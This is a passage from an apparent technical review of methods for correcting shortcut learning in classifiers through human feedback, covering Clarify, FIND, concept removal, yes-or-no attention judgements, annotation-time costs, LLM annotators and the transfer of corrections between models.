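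The expert responded to a real model's explanations, which doesn't happen in most experiments in this field. However, her feedback was a single rule that applied to every image, and Schramowski and colleagues describe the interaction as simulated. The experiment doesn't test the repeated exchange in which a person corrects a model one example after another.

### Describing a failure in words

A rule about the background is easy to apply when a program can find the leaf, but other faults are harder to outline. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets people describe a fault once, in a few words. The system works on image classifiers built on CLIP, a pretrained network that converts images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists.

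The Clarify interface shows labelled images, all from one class, that the developers kept out of training. Images the model classified correctly are on the left, and those it got wrong are on the right. The user compares the two groups and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". Unlike CAIPI, Clarify shows no attribution, so the user has to infer the model's reasons from its errors.

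A program then turns the phrase into a change in training:

1. CLIP converts the phrase and each image into lists of numbers, *e*<sub>t</sub> and *e*<sub>i</sub>. The similarity between them is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (*e*<sub>i</sub> · *e*<sub>t</sub>) / (‖*e*<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖*e*<sub>t</sub>‖).
2. Images with a similarity above a threshold count as containing what the phrase describes. The interface shows this split on the held-out images, with a score for how well it separates errors from correct answers, and the user can reword the phrase.
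3. The program splits the training images of that class in the same way.
4. It retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise the *larger* of the two groups' average losses.

To illustrate the last step, suppose a class contains 950 waterbirds on water with an average loss of 0.1 and 50 waterbirds in forests with an average loss of 2. The overall average is 0.195. A change that raises the loss on water to 0.2 and lowers the loss in forests to 1 would raise the overall average to 0.24, so ordinary training would reject it. But the larger of the two group losses falls from 2 to 1, so Clarify accepts the change. In effect, the phrase "forest" gives the 50 images much more weight without anyone having to label them one by one.

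### What the non-experts achieved

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 non-experts and gave them classifiers for two datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, hair colour correlates with gender. The main measure was accuracy on the subgroup the classifier handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. The participants' descriptions raised this accuracy by an average of 17.1%.

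The table compares the results with those of other methods that use the same pretrained network. DFR retrains the last layer on data with balanced subgroups, and Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing subgroup. Both need each image to be labelled with its subgroup.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst subgroup | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst subgroup | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
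| Standard training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Class-balanced training | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| DFR, with subgroup labels | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Group DRO, with subgroup labels | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

With only a few words of feedback, the best participant did about as well as the methods that use subgroup labels. The average participant did worse than those methods, especially on Waterbirds, where a gain of about 6 points over standard training came with a loss of about 12 points in average accuracy.

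The figures probably overstate Clarify's performance a little. They are based on the phrase from each participant that led to the highest worst-subgroup accuracy, and identifying that phrase requires subgroup labels. A developer without those labels would have to rely on the score in the interface to choose a phrase.

In CelebA, the participants also noticed that the model often misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair, a pattern that the dataset's usual subgroup labels don't cover.

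### Finding new faults in ImageNet

Waterbirds and CelebA are standard tests because researchers already know their shortcuts. To look for unknown ones, Lee and colleagues used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a very large set of photographs in many classes. They found 31 subgroups where the model did badly. For example, it recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars, and it had trouble with weasels in snow. Retraining with the 31 descriptions raised average accuracy on these subgroups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

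This is good evidence that people can find faults in a dataset that many others have studied, but the repaired model still got most of these images wrong. Some descriptions don't name a shortcut. For example, "tea cup", for the class "cup", is a kind of cup that the model often fails to recognise. The annotators found the subgroups in ImageNet's validation images, and the images used to measure the improvement came from the same set, so some of the gain may come from having picked groups where the model happened to do especially badly.

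An automated method, Bias-to-Text, did worse on the ImageNet classes that Lee and colleagues tried. It looks for keywords that describe a model's errors, but its top keywords often just described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. The subgroups it found were easier, with 45.2% accuracy before retraining, and retraining lowered their accuracy slightly to 44.3%.

Clarify also beat RoboShot, which uses a language model to adjust a classifier's text prompts. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was 81.8% for Clarify and 45.2% for RoboShot on Waterbirds, and 88.8% and 82.6% on CelebA. Lee and colleagues note that these comparisons are uneven because the automated methods get no targeted human feedback. They suggest using automated keywords to help people decide where to look.

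### Is a failure easier to describe than the right behaviour?

The main argument for this kind of feedback is that people often can't say how they recognise something. Most people can tell a duck from a crow but would struggle to list every feature that matters. If they see a model fail on ducks in forests, though, they can easily say so. Lee and colleagues call this "negative knowledge", or knowledge of what the model should not rely on. They add that a model that mostly works has few faults to describe, whereas a full list of useful features could be very long.

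Schramowski and colleagues similarly point out that even a plant physiologist can't be sure what a valid explanation looks like for an infected leaf without visible spots, though she can still rule out an explanation based on the agar.

The argument is plausible, but the Clarify study doesn't test it directly, because no group of participants wrote down likely faults before seeing the model. Many people might have guessed that the background would be a problem on Waterbirds, but it is much less likely that anyone would have predicted all 31 ImageNet subgroups.

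People can correct only the faults they see. With Clarify, they find a shortcut by looking at the model's mistakes, so the held-out images must include some on which the shortcut fails. If every waterbird in those images were on water, the right-hand side of the screen would be nearly empty. The hyperspectral network made almost no errors, and only the attributions revealed that it relied on the agar.

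Users also have to notice the pattern and put it into words. Some participants' descriptions were too general, such as "birds" for a bird classifier, and others noticed only large, obvious objects. CLIP must also encode the phrase accurately, which may be a problem with specialised material such as medical images.

The feedback loop can also hide a model's faults. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) constructed a dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. A model trained on only a few of these clusters predicts blue with high confidence everywhere else. Active learning selects examples the model is uncertain about, so it keeps choosing points at the edges of the clusters already found. The person giving feedback sees the model's answers and explanations improve round after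 round, while many red clusters remain undiscovered. Popordanoska and colleagues call this "narrative bias".

Their remedy is to let the person choose the examples, guided by a summary of the whole model. In their prototype, the summary divides the data into ten groups and gives a typical example and the predicted label for each. Simulated users used this summary to pick misclassified points from the worst group, which brought the model up to the level of one trained on all the data. The method still helped when the users were less reliable at finding the worst group. But these results don't show that real people could read such a summary, and summaries of larger models would be harder to understand.

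### Switching off learned features

Another way to show people the whole model is to let them inspect the features it has learned. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) does this with small text classifiers. Each network computes 30 features from a text, and a final layer combines them into a prediction. For each feature, FIND produces a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most strongly. Ten crowdworkers say which class the word cloud fits, if any. If the majority answer doesn't match the class the feature supports, FIND disables the feature.

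The prediction after this edit is

*p* = softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*)*f* + *b*)

where *f* contains the values of the 30 features, *W* the weights that connect them to the classes, and *b* a constant for each class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *Q* is a grid of ones, and ⊙ multiplies it with *W* entry by entry. Disabling a feature sets its column in *Q* to zero, so the feature no longer affects the prediction. FIND then retrains the final layer on the original data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

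In one experiment, again using Christian and atheist posts, the model had learned to recognise atheist posts partly by the names of frequent posters in that group, such as Keith and Gregg. The crowdworkers' answers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion.

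The results for gender bias were mixed. In a classifier that sorts short biographies into surgeons and nurses, the edits reduced the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. But the edits increased bias in a classifier for abusive language. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the crowdworkers reasonably judged those features relevant to abuse.

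Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to disable every feature that involved gendered words. The annotator disabled 18 of the 30 features, which reduced the bias on most measures but lowered the F1 score on the original dataset by 4%. When a feature mixes valid and invalid evidence, a person who can only switch it on or off must either keep the invalid evidence or lose the valid evidence.

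FIND also becomes more laborious as networks grow. Thirty word clouds are manageable, but BERT has 768 features just before its final layer.

### Editing a model's concepts

More recent methods try to give people units that are easier to interpret and edit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. Its method, SHIFT, estimates which features most affect a classifier's output, and a person then inspects those features and removes the irrelevant ones. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of what the person might remove.

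Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced test data, it classified only 24.4% of the worst subgroup correctly. Removing the gender-related features raised this to 76.0%, and retraining afterwards raised it to 89.0%. Attribution made the correction possible, since the training data alone could not have separated gender from profession.

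Removing features doesn't always work as well. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies networks that first score a set of concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and then predict the label from those scores. Six users chose which concepts to remove from two kinds of model. PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts, shown as image patches, while Post-hoc CBM has 10 to 30, described in words. The table shows worst-subgroup accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, another image dataset with known shortcuts.

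| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Removal alone slightly helped PIP-Net but substantially hurt Post-hoc CBM, which had few useful concepts left. Ordinary retraining reintroduced shortcuts. For example, after users removed "beach", "sea" and "lake", the retrained model began to use "water".

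This seems to conflict with SHIFT, where retraining helped. A likely reason is that SHIFT had already removed almost all the gender information that retraining could have used. After the edit, the classifier's outputs matched gender only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the bottleneck model, other concepts still described the background.

Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to change the training data:

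1. Score every training image on the removed concepts.
2. Shuffle the labels in a copy of these scores, so that the concepts no longer predict the label.
3. Train a small classifier to estimate the probability *η* that a given combination of scores and label comes from the shuffled copy, and give the image a weight of *η*/(1 − *η*).
4. Add patches or pictures of the removed concepts to images with low weights, keep their labels, and retrain.

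If waterbirds on grass make up 1% of the real data but 10% of the shuffled data, *η* is 10/11 and each of those images gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on beaches get a low weight. The fourth step resembles CAIPI's counterexamples, except that users object to a concept once instead of marking individual images.

CBDebug gave the best worst-subgroup result in three of the four rows. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, the weights without the added pictures did slightly better, at 55.6%. That model's results also varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

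Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model choose the concepts. On CelebA this raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, though average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated version of SHIFT, in which a small classifier trained to predict the shortcut selects the features to remove. Nobody has to inspect the features, but somebody still has to know what the shortcut is. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to remove that requirement too. But a fully automatic method can't take into account what the user wants, and Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept that will work well in practice.

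Other methods avoid retraining. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates the parameters that training would have produced without the labels for an unwanted concept. This saves computing time, but if retraining would bring the shortcut back, a good estimate of retraining presumably would too. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) treats the shortcut as a made-up class and edits only the one weight in the network that contributes most to recognising it.

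A recent example from physics shows that such edits can be precise but may be less effective in larger models. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, and that had an unwanted response to certain faint neutral particles. The researchers found the corresponding direction in the model's internal activity and removed it from three attention heads, the parts that determine which particles the model draws on. This changed 1,533 parameters, reduced the response to 0.11 and left accuracy on unmodified jets unchanged. The remaining response was 0.35 in a medium-sized model and 0.58 in a large one, even though the researchers edited four heads in the large model.

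## How much human time does each approach take?

Annotating before training takes more human time as the dataset grows, while correcting afterwards takes more as the number of models grows, because someone has to inspect each one.

| When | Task | What the time depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write instructions, then train and test annotators | How hard the task is |
| Before training | Mark the examples | Number of examples |
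| After training | Train a first model | Mostly computing time |
| After training | Inspect explanations or errors | Number inspected, for each model |
| After training | Correct the faults | Number of faults found, for each model |
| After training | Retrain and inspect again | Number of rounds |

### How long it takes to mark an example

The time needed to make a single mark varies widely. In the table below, the times for outlining an object come from *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), and those for drawing a box come from *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018). In *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016), Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues measured how long people take to judge a box that a program has drawn. The time for a short review comes from Joshi and colleagues, and the other times for text come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with human rationales.

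| Task | Average or typical time |
|---|---|
| Outline an object in a photograph | 79 to 315 seconds |
| Draw a box around it, older method | 42 seconds |
| Draw a box by clicking on the object's four outermost points | 7.4 seconds |
| Say whether a ready-made box is right | 1.6 seconds |
| Mark the important words in a short review, with the label given | 110 seconds |
| Mark all the evidence in a long film review | 5 minutes |
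| Mark all the evidence in a passage of 800 to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) | 21 minutes |
| Mark all the evidence in a medical article | 31 minutes |

The 42 seconds include checking the box and looking for other objects, so the drawing itself became only about three times faster, from 25.5 to 7.4 seconds.

Annotating 10,000 medical articles at 31 minutes each would take about 5,200 hours, and the annotators would have to be medical professionals. Marking everything in advance is realistic when the task is drawing boxes on photographs, but hardly realistic for long documents that require experts.

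Written explanations may cost even more than highlights. Hartmann and Sonntag suspect so, but they found no study that had timed both.

### Do all the examples need marks?

In *ER-Test*, Joshi and colleagues studied several ways to reduce the work. They trained BigBird, a pretrained language model that can read long texts, on short film reviews, then tested it on more reviews of the same kind and on three other sources. The training loss penalised the average absolute difference between the human marks and the model's attributions (here, each input value multiplied by its gradient).

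| Marks used in training | Same source | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| All examples | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Word list | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 94.4 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| 5%, chosen with a model's help | 93.9 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 15%, chosen with a model's help | 94.3 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
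| 50%, chosen with a model's help | 93.2 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.5 |

The marks made almost no difference on familiar reviews but helped on unfamiliar ones. On natural language inference, the best variant raised the F1 score on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.2 to 55.3. But the results depended heavily on the method, and one variant, which used a separate model to produce the explanations, lowered accuracy on long film reviews to 74.7%.

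Joshi and colleagues made the word list by combining two existing lists of positive and negative expressions, with about 170,000 entries in total. About 93% of the training reviews contained at least one entry. The model did as well with the word list as with individual marks on unfamiliar reviews, and slightly better on pairs of original and edited reviews. On those pairs, it got every version right in 83.5% of cases with the word list, 81.5% with individual marks and 73.9% with no marks.

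The list did less well on artificial tests of particular skills, such as handling typos, negation or changed names. Only one of the variants that used it had a lower average failure rate than the model without marks.

Lists can also backfire. In hate speech detection, Joshi and colleagues used a list of words for social groups, such as "Muslim" and "gay", that the model should ignore. They tried five measures of disagreement, and four increased the differences in false alarms between groups. Only the least strict measure, which requires only that important words score higher than unimportant ones, reduced them.

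### Letting a model choose what to mark

The rows for 5%, 15% and 50% in the table combine the two approaches. Joshi and colleagues first trained a model without marks and used it to rank the training examples. The best of their four rankings started with examples in which even the highest attribution scores were low, so no word stood out. Ranking examples by the model's confidence in the correct label was less reliable. With 50% of the examples marked, choosing those with the lowest confidence cut accuracy on Yelp to 77.7%.

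Encouragingly, 5% of the marks did as well as all of them, but 15% and 50% did worse than 5%, which is hard to explain if the marks are correct. Noise is a likely reason, because each figure averages only three training runs, and the runs without marks had a standard deviation of 6.8 points on long film reviews.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, with the same base model, the same training data and 15 runs per method. Their F1 score on long film reviews was 91.0 without marks, 91.1 with the method used in the table, and 93.1 when they guided the model's attention instead. Both gains are much smaller than the 5.7 points in *ER-Test*. The researchers also found that a few poor runs had a large effect on the averages, and that marks seem to make such runs rarer. So the marks may do more to prevent poor runs than to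 improve typical ones.

### Do 30 minutes of rationales match 24 hours of labels?

Joshi and colleagues also timed the work. They hired 178 crowdworkers to annotate the same 200 short reviews, with three workers for each review:

- choosing a label took 140.56 seconds
- marking a rationale, with the correct label given, took 110.31 seconds
- doing both took 263.10 seconds

Doing both took nearly twice as long as labelling alone, much as Zaidan and colleagues had found that rationales doubled annotation time.

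These times seem long for short reviews. The workers received $0.25 for a label, $0.30 for a rationale and $0.35 for both, and Joshi and colleagues report that everyone earned at least $16 an hour. At that rate, a label would have taken at most 56 seconds, a rationale 68 and both 79. The recorded times may include pauses.

They then used the times to work out how many annotations people could make in a given amount of time. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, they added either rationales for those reviews or new labelled reviews, with or without rationales. They concluded that 30 minutes spent adding rationales gave about the same performance on unfamiliar reviews as 24 hours spent labelling.

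This would make a rationale far more useful than a label for the time it takes, but the comparison is between 16 rationales and 615 labels, again with only three runs each. Joshi and colleagues show the results on unfamiliar reviews only as a graph, but they give exact numbers for two other tests, the one with original and edited reviews and one with held-out reviews from the same source as the training data.

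| Additional annotation | Original and edited versions all right | Held-out reviews, same source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 91.0 |
| 30 minutes of rationales (16) | 72.2 | 91.2 |
| 24 hours of labels (615) | 71.6 | 92.4 |
| 24 hours of rationales (783) | 73.4 | 91.2 |
| 48 hours of rationales (1,556) | 73.4 | 91.2 |
| 48 hours of labels (1,229) | 77.1 | 92.7 |
| 48 hours of both (657) | 78.7 | 92.4 |

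On the edited reviews, 30 minutes of rationales matched 24 hours of labels, but so did using no additional annotation. The standard deviations for these three results range from 4 to 9 points. On the held-out reviews, 24 hours of labels were clearly better than 30 minutes of rationales.

Another problem is that the largest rationale budget allows time for 1,556 rationales, but there were only 1,000 reviews to annotate. The results for 24 and 48 hours are identical to two decimal places, including their standard deviations, and Joshi and colleagues don't explain why. The study's times per item are useful, but it doesn't establish that half an hour of rationales is worth a day of labels.

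In a much larger study, adding labelled reports improved accuracy more than adding highlighted passages. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to find the primary site of a cancer from pathology reports. They started with 87,252 reports and added either 96,679 highlighted passages, each as a short training example, or the same number of labelled reports. The passages raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, and the reports raised it to 90.3%. With a stronger network, accuracy was 90.0% without additions, 90.4% with the passages and 90.8% with the extra reports.

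Metzner and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. But they compared equal numbers of items, which don't necessarily take equal time. The average report has 594 words and the average highlight 14, and specialists made the highlights while checking reports that an earlier model had classified. Specialists who disagreed with the model had to give the correct diagnosis anyway, so highlighting the evidence may have added little time. The test reports also came from the same registries as the training reports, and in *ER-Test* rationales helped least when the test and training data came from the same source.

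### When does marking everything pay off?

How many models would developers have to train before marking everything in advance becomes cheaper than correcting each model? Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and a mark takes 110 seconds, as in *ER-Test*. Marking everything then takes

10,000 × 110 s = 1,100,000 s ≈ 306 hours

For feedback after training, suppose a person inspects 200 explanations at 30 seconds each and corrects 50 of them at 110 seconds each:

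200 × 30 s + 50 × 110 s = 11,500 s ≈ 3.2 hours

The 30 seconds and the numbers of explanations and corrections are assumptions. The first total is about 96 times the second. If both approaches produce equally good models, and corrections to one model don't help with the next, marking everything saves time only after about 96 models.

| Scenario | Marking in advance | Correcting each model | Break-even |
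|---|---|---|---|
| All examples marked | 306 hours | 3.2 hours | 96 models |
| All examples marked, at 68 seconds per mark | 189 hours | 2.6 hours | 72 models |
| 5% of examples marked | 15.3 hours | 3.2 hours | 5 models |
| All examples marked, 2,000 explanations inspected per model | 306 hours | 18.2 hours | 17 models |
| 5% of examples marked, 2,000 explanations inspected per model | 15.3 hours | 18.2 hours | 1 model |

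The time per mark has only a modest effect on the comparison because both approaches include marking. The comparison depends much more on how many examples need marks and how many explanations people have to read before they find the faults. If a fault is rare, a person may have to read thousands of explanations to find it, in which case marking 5% of the data takes less time, even for a single model.

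Equal quality is a strong assumption, since 50 corrections may not improve a model as much as 10,000 marks. The second assumption, that corrections don't carry over to later models, favours marking in advance. If they did carry over, each later model would need less human work, and the break-even point would move further away.

Some corrections require almost no marking by hand, as with the plant physiologist's single rule about the background of the leaf images. If people can state such a rule before training, or have a ready-made word list, annotating in advance takes little time, even for the first model.

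### Answering yes or no

Feedback after training also takes much less human time if people only judge an explanation instead of redrawing it. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) tests this with a system called Crayon, which first computes an attribution map for each training image with Grad-CAM. Two crowdworkers then answer one question about the map, such as whether it mainly highlights the bird. Crayon uses the image as guidance only if they agree. The study involved 5,893 workers.

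The answers enter the loss through two new terms. *M* is the original map, with values between 0 and 1, and *M*′ is the map of the network during retraining. The sums run over all positions in the image:

- for a "yes", Σ *M*′(1 − *M*), which penalises attention outside the approved area
- for a "no", Σ *M*′*M*, which penalises attention inside the rejected area

A "no" gives less information than a "yes". Suppose an image has three parts, the original map is 1 on the water, 0.2 on the bird and 0 on the sky, and both workers answer "no". If the network's map doesn't change, the second term is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04. It falls to 0.4 if the bird and the water swap values, and to 0, the best possible value, if all the attention moves to the sky. Only the ordinary loss for wrong labels pushes the network towards the bird.

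The results fit this account. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst subgroup was 67.4% with only the "yes" answers, 46.6% with only the "no" answers, and 72.3% with both.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst subgroup | CelebA, worst subgroup | ImageNet-9, backgrounds shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 28.4 | 32.6 | 78.3 |
| Gradient penalty with exact outlines | 54.0 | 42.2 | 80.1 |
| Boxes around the relevant parts | 66.4 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
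| Crayon, judgements of maps | 72.3 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| Crayon, maps and neurons | 76.0 | 84.4 | 81.7 |

Simple answers did better than exact outlines, which is surprising. The outlines and boxes came from the datasets or from a program, so this isn't a comparison between two groups of annotators. The CelebA task was to recognise a smile, and the program drew boxes over the eyes and mouth of every face. Hair colour was the shortcut, but the boxes included parts of the cheeks, where hair often falls. The methods also use different losses, so some of Crayon's advantage may come from its loss rather than the type of annotation.

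Lee, Payani and Chau don't report how long the answers took. At the 1.6 seconds that people needed to judge a box, two answers for each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take 4.3 hours, compared with about 105 hours to outline the birds at 79 seconds each. But a blurry attention map is probably harder to judge than a box. At 5 seconds per answer, the total would be 13.3 hours, more than the 9.9 hours needed to draw all the boxes with the fast method.

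Crayon still reached 69.7% on the worst subgroup with judgements on only 500 images. At 5 seconds per answer, that is about 1.4 hours of work. Retraining took about 5 minutes on one graphics card for Waterbirds, and 75 minutes for the 45,405 images of ImageNet-9.

For the last row of the table, workers also judged what individual neurons (units near the network's output) respond to. They saw three image patches that strongly activate each neuron, and Crayon removed the neuron if most of its patches were irrelevant. Waterbirds required 2,060 of these judgements. The number of judgements depends mainly on the size of the network, so a larger dataset wouldn't add much work. But workers had to judge nearly all the neurons before removal had its full effect.

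People can also produce ordinary annotations, such as boxes around objects, by answering yes or no. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with images labelled only with the objects they contain, and had a program guess a box for each object. Annotators accepted or rejected each box. The program then learned from the accepted boxes and searched elsewhere in the images whose boxes were rejected. After several rounds, the resulting object detectors were almost as good as ones trained on hand-drawn boxes, and annotation took between a ninth and a sixth of the time.

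Clarify is cheaper still in some cases, because a few minutes of interaction can produce a phrase that covers a whole group of images.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can now do much of the annotation. For simple labels, the savings were already large in 2024, when *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* estimated that labeling 1,000 texts by hand would take 12.5 hours and cost about $187. Using a language model to label them and then training a classifier on those labels cost less than $15.

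*LIME-LLM* (2026) needed rationales, or word-level marks, for two datasets that had none. The researchers marked 30 examples from each by hand, used them to refine the instructions for a language model, and had the model do the rest of the marking. On CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the model's marks agreed well with human ones (F1 score of 0.88). On the other dataset, the researchers stopped at about 6,000 examples because of the cost of using the model.

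High agreement on well-known datasets can be misleading. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) warns that language models may have seen the test examples, and possibly the human rationales, during training. The models might do less well on a company's private documents.

A common compromise is to have a language model draft the annotations and people check them. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, annotators verified and refined solutions written by language models. The annotators still had to be experts, with competition experience at bronze-medal level or above, and had to pass a 30-item test before starting.

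Checking a model's suggestions doesn't always take less time than annotating from scratch. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to assign themes to quotes from community conversations. This took an average of 54.3 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66.2 and 91.1 seconds with suggestions from a language model, depending on the model and how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Part of the increase comes from an extra question people answered about how helpful the suggestions were, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time.

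People also adopted many of the suggestions, which shifted the distribution of labels, and they felt more confident about their work. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to grade the language models, the models' scores went up. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models similarly swayed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. A person who checks machine-made rationales may therefore approve marks they would not have made themselves.

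Suggestions work better when people can easily see whether they are right. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022) timed only one annotator, who outlined 253 objects in video frames, once by hand and once with AI tools. The tools reduced the time from 50.5 to 37.5 seconds per object, and the outlines were just as accurate. The result makes sense, since a wrong outline is much easier to spot than a doubtful theme.

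Machine annotation could greatly lower the break-even point. If a language model marks all 10,000 examples and a person checks each one in 30 seconds, the human work falls from 306 hours to 83, and marking everything breaks even after about 26 models. If people check only 5% of the marks, the human work falls to about 4 hours and the break-even point to two models. But a language model can also inspect a trained model's explanations, and if it did most of that work, feedback after training would take less human time too.

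## Do corrections made for one model help another?

The break-even figures above assume that corrections to one model don't help with the next. Researchers often call such corrections "model-specific", but the term can refer to the method, the feedback or the data.

### What "model-specific" can mean

- **The method works only with certain models.** The gradient penalty needs a model with gradients, and FIND needs a network whose learned features people can switch off.
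- **The feedback responds to one model's faults.** If a person objects to snow because one classifier relied on it, the objection does little for a classifier that never relied on snow.
- **One model selected the examples.** In active learning, another model might have selected different examples.

Corrections made in response to one model can still be used to train others. CAIPI's counterexamples can train any kind of classifier, although people create them in response to one model's explanations, using examples that model selected. Similarly, Bekkemoen and Langseth's "model specific" feedback consists of marks that other networks could train on.

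### Which feedback is easiest to reuse?

The table ranks five forms of feedback from the easiest to reuse to the hardest.

| Feedback | What a second model needs | Why it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales | A training method that uses marks | The model may already use the marked parts |
| Text descriptions, as in Clarify | A program that finds the matching examples | The model may do well on those examples |
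| Counterexamples | Ordinary training | The model may not rely on the part that changed |
| Corrected attributions | A comparable attribution and a loss that uses it | The model may rely on something nobody rejected |
| Disabled internal features | A matching feature | The model may not have one |

This order is mostly inferred from what each form of feedback contains. The experiments in this section test parts of it, but none compares all five forms on the same pair of models.

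Reusable feedback also isn't guaranteed to help. Rationales are at the top of the table because people write them without seeing any model, but the marks that gave Kamp and colleagues their clearest gain helped only one of four models.

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) comes close to testing whether corrections stored as data carry over from one language model to another, although programs made the corrections. It used 100,000 training examples to discourage models from inventing things when they fill gaps in computer code. Training on the same examples improved models from three families (Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder2 and CodeLlama) by 15 to 35 percentage points on a test of such errors. Part of the gain came from teaching the models when to stop writing. The errors in the training data were also synthetic, so the result is better evidence for reusing general corrections than for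 reusing feedback on one model's faults.

In the other experiment, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) marked the critical tokens in worked solutions and trained models on those tokens alone. Marks on solutions by Qwen2.5-7B helped two related models, but not as much as marks on their own solutions. OLMo2-7B, which belongs to another family, did 4.7 points worse when trained on Qwen's full solutions than on its own. Training it on only the marked tokens recovered 4.8 points.

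### Moving a correction inside the network

A disabled feature is hard to reuse because feature 12 in one network has no particular connection with feature 12 in another. The two networks may not even have the same number of features. Researchers can try to translate between them by running both on the same texts and recording their hidden states, the lists of numbers inside each network. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits a map from the states of model A to those of model B:

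*h*<sub>B</sub> ≈ *M* *h*<sub>A</sub> + *b*

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers *v* to its state. If *v* steers model A, the corresponding change for model B is to add *M* *v*, because the map turns *h*<sub>A</sub> + *v* into (*M* *h*<sub>A</sub> + *b*) + *M* *v*.

A detector needs a map in the other direction, *h*<sub>A</sub> ≈ *N* *h*<sub>B</sub> + *c*. If the weights *w* detect a concept in A through the score *w* · *h*<sub>A</sub>, substituting the map gives

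*w* · *h*<sub>A</sub> ≈ (*N*<sup>T</sup>*w*) · *h*<sub>B</sub> + *w* · *c*

The weights for B are therefore *N*<sup>T</sup>*w*, where *N*<sup>T</sup> is *N* with its rows and columns swapped. Both translations work only to the extent that the map can match the two models' representations of the concept.

In practice, the results are uneven. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) similarly mapped directions from small models to larger ones. But in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), directions that make a model answer in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, and directions for following formatting instructions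 gave weaker results.

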